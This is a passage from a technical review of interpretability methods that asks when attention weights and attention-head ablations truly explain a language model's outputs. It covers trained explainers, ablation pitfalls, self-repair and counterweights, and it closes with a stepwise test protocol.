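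Their other experiments suggest that an explainer's similarity to the target model matters more than whether it is the same model. In one, explainers described what kinds of text activate particular directions in Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors. A language model compared these descriptions with reference descriptions and scored them out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on itself, and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, which isn't a significant difference. Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model, scored 70.3. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, the version trained to follow instructions scored 57.1, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5.

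The trained explainer is also not identical to the model it explains, because fine-tuning changes the copy while the target stays fixed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strict sense. They recommend checking such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high, which seems right since the explainer gets about one case in six wrong.

Unlike AT2, this approach can in principle handle interactions, because the explainer reads the whole text instead of adding up separate scores. It also gives the new answer, not just the size of the effect. But the experiment covers only one conspicuous line at the end of each prompt, so it doesn't show how well the explainer would rank every word in a long document.

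### Where the explanatory mapping comes from

AT2 most clearly separates what the attention layers contribute from what the explainer adds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues started training with equal coefficients for all heads, which is the same as plain averaging. For Phi-3.5-mini, this starting point scored poorly, but after training the scores were nearly as good as those from dozens of ablations of the same text. The language model did not change during training, so the information was already in its attention weights. The explainer turned that information into an explanation using coefficients it learned from ablations.

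Training an explainer leaves the model unchanged, whereas supervising the attention layer changes the model and may alter the heatmap more than it alters what the model relies on. However, someone who looks at the model's heatmaps gains nothing from the explainer unless they also have its coefficients. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, so there is no simple rule about which heads to look at in a new model.

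A large coefficient doesn't establish that the model relies on that head either. A head can get one just because where it attends correlates with which sources matter. In the bracket experiment described earlier, some heads predicted a behaviour that they weakened. AT2's ablations remove sources from the input but leave the heads in place, so they test whether a source matters, but not whether it matters because of the heads with large coefficients.

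It is also unclear how much of AT2's accuracy depends on attention. In Kendiukhov's study of gene networks, attention predicted the effects of silencing genes fairly well, but simple properties of each gene predicted them better. A similar check for AT2 would fit an explainer to features computed from the text alone, such as a source's position, the rarity of its words and how many of them reappear in the response. In the football example, matching the numbers in the response to those in the report would have found the right tokens without any attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with gradients, average attention and direct ablation, but not with such a baseline. Their results show that attention weights are sufficient to predict ablation effects about as well as a per-example model does, but not whether the weights are necessary.

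## When an ablation supports a causal claim

To find out whether the heads with large coefficients in AT2 help produce the response, an experimenter would have to remove those heads. Researchers often do this with transformers, but the results can mislead. A head can look important because the ablation damaged something else, or unimportant because the outcome measure couldn't detect the loss or another component compensated for it.

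### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program that ablates heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The program should have zeroed one head at a time, but it zeroed something else.

A layer joins its heads' outputs and multiplies them by its output matrix. This mixes the heads, so every entry of the result can contain contributions from all twelve. The program zeroed a twelfth of the entries after this multiplication, so the zeroed entries did not correspond to a single head.

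If two heads output 3 and 1, and the output matrix computes their sum and difference, the layer's result is (4, 2). Zeroing the first head before the multiplication gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first entry after the multiplication gives (0, 2), which removes the second head's contribution to that entry and keeps the first head's contribution to the second entry.

Huang ran both versions on a copying task to see how much this matters. Each prompt listed four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang measured how far ablating each of the 144 heads lowered the log-probability of the right word. The faulty and correct measurements had a correlation of only 0.057 across heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

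The mistake is easy to make because the attention module in the standard software returns its output only after the multiplication. It is also hard to notice because the faulty ablation still changes the model's predictions and produces a ranking of heads. To catch it, Huang's code checks that the intervention zeroes exactly one head's part of the matrix's input and leaves the rest unchanged, and that switching it off restores the original output.

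### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly. It scored 0% on Huang's control task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, so no ablation can appear to harm addition in this model. Copying accuracy can fall, but only if the ablation makes some other word more probable than the right one.

Log-probability can show damage in both cases. On the copying task, the right word's log-probability averaged −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which would reduce the probability from 44% to about 29%. The right word may still be the most probable one at 29%, in which case accuracy would not change.

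A floor effect can also make a head look specialised when it isn't. In GPT-2 small, accuracy on addition would stay at 0% whichever head a researcher removed, so someone who saw only copying get worse could wrongly conclude that the head was specialised for copying. By Huang's figures, removing the five heads that mattered most for copying also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27, two-thirds of the effect on copying.

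### Matched controls

Whichever five heads rank highest will look important in the data used to rank them. Huang therefore chose the heads using half of the copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five but none of the chosen heads.

The table gives the mean fall in log-probability when one head is ablated at a time. The ranges in brackets contain the middle 90% of the control sets.

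| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying, random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Copying, heads from the same layers | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Copying minus addition, chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus addition, random heads | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

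None of the control sets matched the chosen heads' effect on copying. The comparison within layers is important because four of the five heads chosen in GPT-2 are in the first two layers, where damage can affect everything the model computes later. If that alone explained the result, other heads in those layers would have had similar effects.

The last two rows test whether the heads matter more for copying than for addition. In GPT-2, about 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference between tasks as the chosen heads. Huang reran the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having decided in advance to report the result. The effect on copying still exceeded both controls, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The controls support the claim that these heads matter for copying in GPT-2, but not that they are specialised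 for it. In DistilGPT2, the heads passed both tests.

Huang doesn't claim to know what the heads compute. The experiment also used only one split of the prompts and only zero ablation.

### Compensation

Even a correct ablation with good controls can underestimate a head's effect if later components compensate for its removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this compensation, called self-repair, on ordinary text in several model families.

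A transformer adds the output of each component to a running sum and computes its prediction from the total. The researchers could therefore calculate how much a head adds directly to the score, or logit, of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and measured how far the logit fell. If a head directly adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

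Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, self-repair restored very little of the head's contribution on some tokens and more than all of it on others, so the model sometimes did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to feedforward neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components write and have less to erase once a head is gone. Another part comes from normalisation. Before computing the prediction, the model divides the running sum by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the sum makes the sum shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

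change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

### Counterweights

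In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some later components, which they call counterweights, already oppose a signal in the intact model. When an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too. In their account, this weaker opposition looks like self-repair but is not a reaction to damage.

A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a dormant backup. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the right answer. Removing it lowers the score by 1 if a backup then starts adding 1, or if a counterweight that had been subtracting 1 stops.

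To separate the two, Ahmad and colleagues changed a signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two feedforward neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to different points on a scale, λ. At λ = 1, a neuron has its normal value. At λ = −1, it has its value for a matched statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between the two. A dormant backup should contribute nothing new until the signal falls below some level. A counterweight should change steadily, following

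contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and γ is negative.

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three points predicted two intermediate points with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

This is good evidence that counterweights exist, but it doesn't establish that they explain all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsity. The neurons they altered are in feedforward layers, not attention layers. Their evidence on heads comes from GPT-2 small and a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, all as counterweights,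 and the other three remain unexplained.

They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Both figures could be right, because removing a head's output often shortens the running sum, while giving a neuron its value from the opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so.

A null result means something different under each account. If a backup took over, the intact model may have relied on the head in a way the ablation hid, so the experimenter should also ablate the suspected backups. If a counterweight was already cancelling the head, the null result correctly measures the head's net effect in the intact model. It still doesn't show that the head contributed nothing, and the head could have a large effect on texts where the counterweight is inactive.

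Researchers can distinguish between the two accounts by varying the strength of the intervention. Holding all later components at their original values isn't enough on its own, because it exposes the head's direct effect in both cases.

A null result can have causes other than backups and counterweights. Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, trained adjustable gates on the heads of language models and classified each head as helping with a task, interfering with it or being irrelevant to it. They found that a model can contain several small sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Removing one head from a set may therefore have no effect, even though that set can perform the task on its own.

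### What replaces the missing part

Zero ablation may not remove a signal, because zero may be an extreme value for the component. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Setting it to 0 reverses the signal for the true statement, since it moves the neuron past the value for "false" (λ = −2). For the false statement, it doubles the signal, since it moves the neuron further from the value for "true" (λ = 2).

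Using the mean, 2, would put both statements at λ = 0. But if another pair has the values 5 and 4, replacing the 5 with 2 gives λ = −5. Ahmad and colleagues point out that pairs whose values are close together therefore receive large doses, and that the experimenter doesn't choose the size of the dose.

Rushing and Nanda found this problem in Pythia-160M. When they zeroed one head in the last layer, the logit of the correct token sometimes rose even though the head had been supporting that token. Only normalisation could have caused this, because no later component reads the head's output. A researcher relying on zero ablation could have concluded that the head was harmful.

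Removing words raises the same difficulty, because the text that remains may be unlike anything the model has seen. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention and gradient explanations of seven language models in two ways. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with text from other examples. They then calculated how much of the prediction survived:

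(score with the kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

They compared this share with the results for 50 random token sets of the same size, using the same intervention. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beat, so 50% is chance. The random sets produce equally unnatural texts, so the comparison cancels out much of the general effect of unnaturalness.

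| Model, task and explanation | Win rate, rest deleted | Win rate, rest replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks slightly more faithful than gradients under deletion and much less faithful under replacement. This case is extreme, since the median gap between the two interventions for attention was 1.7 percentage points across 21 pairings of a model with a short-text dataset. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both interventions and trusting results more when the two agree. Neither intervention is neutral. Replacement text, for example, can add its own evidence, even though the researchers filtered out words that indicate a label.

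Under deletion, attention had a win rate above 50% in 24 of 28 combinations of a model and an English dataset, though often only slightly above it. On SST-2, its win rates ranged from 45.4% to 68.4%. Basu and Chakraborty emphasise that 18 of the 56 attention and gradient explanations they tested this way did worse than random. Fourteen of these were gradient explanations, and only two had win rates below 40%, so most were only slightly worse than random.

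The random baseline is also fairly easy to beat. Random tokens include many articles and prepositions, so an explanation could beat them just by containing more nouns and adjectives. Drawing random words of the same type as those in the explanation would be a stricter test, much as Huang's controls from the same layers are stricter than controls from anywhere in the model.

### Moving a head's output to another prompt

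An ablation can show that a head matters without showing what it contributes. Suppose a head attends to the word "after" in a question about clock times, and the model answers less accurately without that head. This doesn't establish that the head's output carries an instruction to add. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests claims of this kind by moving a head's output from one prompt to another. If the output carries an instruction to add, moving it into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add.

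Quirke first collected three weaker kinds of evidence. Removing five selected heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on questions about adding and subtracting times, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Simple classifiers could extract information about the task from the heads' outputs. Restoring the most important head's original output, over the prompt only, repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

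The transfer then failed. Quirke moved this head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. In the control, where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose even more, by 1.338. So the head's output had carried general context between the prompts, not the operation.

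Quirke reports the same test for seven other heads or groups of heads whose restored output had repaired most of the damage, and none transferred a computation cleanly. In Llama-3-8B, for example, restoring one head's output repaired all the damage on questions about digits, but moving that output to another prompt changed the score of the intended answer by only 0.001.

These failures don't prove that the heads carry no operation, because the test may not be sensitive enough to detect one. Quirke checked this by inserting a vector known to represent a task. The vector raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt included an explicit instruction to do the opposite. The transfer tests on heads resemble the second case. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, the method did override an explicit instruction, but only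 one of three training runs produced a representation that Quirke could test. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

An attention map can be faithful even when the transfer fails. A head might attend to the words that matter and pass on information that is useful only alongside the rest of the same prompt. But the failed transfer shows that we can't conclude the head carries the instruction to add just because it attends to "after" and the answer depends on it.

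### Why a head attends where it does

An attention map can be faithful and still explain very little. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at the word "Aunt". The model adds "Sally", and its important heads attend to the earlier "Sally". The attention map identifies the right input but doesn't show why the heads attended to it.

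The attention score can be broken down to answer this. With a head's query and key matrices combined into one matrix, Ω, its score for a pair of tokens is

score = xᵀΩy

where x is the vector of the token doing the attending and y that of the token receiving attention. If x is the sum of parts a and b, and y is the sum of parts c and d, the score is exactly

aᵀΩc + aᵀΩd + bᵀΩc + bᵀΩd

Each term is the contribution of one pair of parts. Kamath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used features as the parts. A separate network had learned to find these features in the model's vectors, and many of them respond to a recognisable concept.

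In the Aunt Sally text, part of the score came from a feature on "Sally" for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed that feature only in the attention calculation of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. They had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, altering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

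A heatmap averaged over heads can also hide what determines the answer. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. "Banana" can therefore receive a lot of attention in both cases, but the answer depends on which heads attend to it. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature for yellow and added one for red in the inputs to these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

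Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for causes of attention without training a separate network. They use singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, to divide Ω into a small number of directions along which tokens can match. They then look for the fewest earlier components whose contributions along a few of these directions account for the attention. Their summary of the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, reports that some of these signals control whether a head attends to an attention sink.

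The first version of the method avoided the softmax by comparing a token's score with the average score of the other tokens. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that this shortcut included components that did not affect the attention. Their new version removes contributions one by one, recalculating the actual attention weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. On the task of identifying who receives something, the average trace in GPT-2 small shrank from 205 components to 85 and from 639 connections to 154. An automatic test found fitting short descriptions for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

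Removing these signals often changed task performance but left the model's internal vectors almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The objection about unfamiliar inputs is therefore less serious here than for zeroing a whole head.

Kamath and colleagues break down the attention score before the softmax, which doesn't automatically show why a head passed over the other tokens. Franco and colleagues account for the softmax, but their criterion is whether the attention would have disappeared, not whether the prediction would have changed. Tracing therefore explains an attention weight, but showing that the weight affects the output still requires an intervention.

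### The case for head ablation

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review work on attention heads and argue that ablation is the strongest method for establishing what causes a model's behaviour. Their main reason, which is sound, is that a heatmap records what happened in one run, and no number of heatmaps can show what would have happened without a head. They also report that heads with readable patterns have often proved dispensable, while some heads with obscure patterns were essential.

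Kadem and Zheng say that if removing a head makes performance worse, the head must have been contributing. Huang's audit shows that this holds only if the program actually removed the head, and even then the replacement value may have caused the damage. Kadem and Zheng acknowledge this second problem. They add that heads often serve several purposes, that different outcome measures can rank the same heads differently, and that ablation mostly tests whether a component is necessary, not whether it fully explains the behaviour.

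Parts of the review's history are unreliable. It cites Serrano and Smith for a comparison across BERT's heads, but their 2019 experiments didn't include multi-head attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments used a single attention layer over a BiLSTM, so they aren't evidence about head ablation either.

The larger problem in judging whether attention explains inputs is that a head can matter a great deal even if its attention map is a poor guide to the inputs. A claim about the weights therefore needs tests on the inputs and weights as well as on the head.

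### A test protocol

The order below puts the cheapest checks first, because a failure there makes the later results meaningless.

1. **State the claim.** Name the head, or the formula that combines several heads. Say which output the weights should explain and whether they should rank words or hidden states.
2. **Check the intervention.** Confirm that it changes only the intended part and that switching it off restores the original output. Measure the effect on the model's predictions and not on another attention map, which is probably what happened with the regulatory heads in Geneformer.
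3. **Check the outcome measure.** Use a continuous one, such as log-probability, and make sure that the model is not at floor or ceiling on either the main task or the control task.
4. **Remove the highlighted inputs.** Compare the effect with that of removing equally many random inputs of the same type, on texts that played no part in choosing the head. Use at least two kinds of replacement. If the highlighted inputs don't beat the controls under both, the test has not shown the weights to be faithful.
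5. **Change the weights and leave the inputs alone.** Move attention from the highlighted tokens to others, and make the same change in comparable heads as a control. If step 4 succeeds and this step has no effect, the weights may only correlate with the inputs that matter.
6. **Follow up null results.** Before accepting one, repeat the test on groups of heads, with later components held at their original values, and at several strengths.
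7. **Test any claim about the head's role separately.** Trace which features cause the attention, and try to transfer the head's output to another prompt, with controls that keep the answer or the computation the same.
8. **Repeat the tests** on other kinds of text and, where possible, on models trained from other random seeds.
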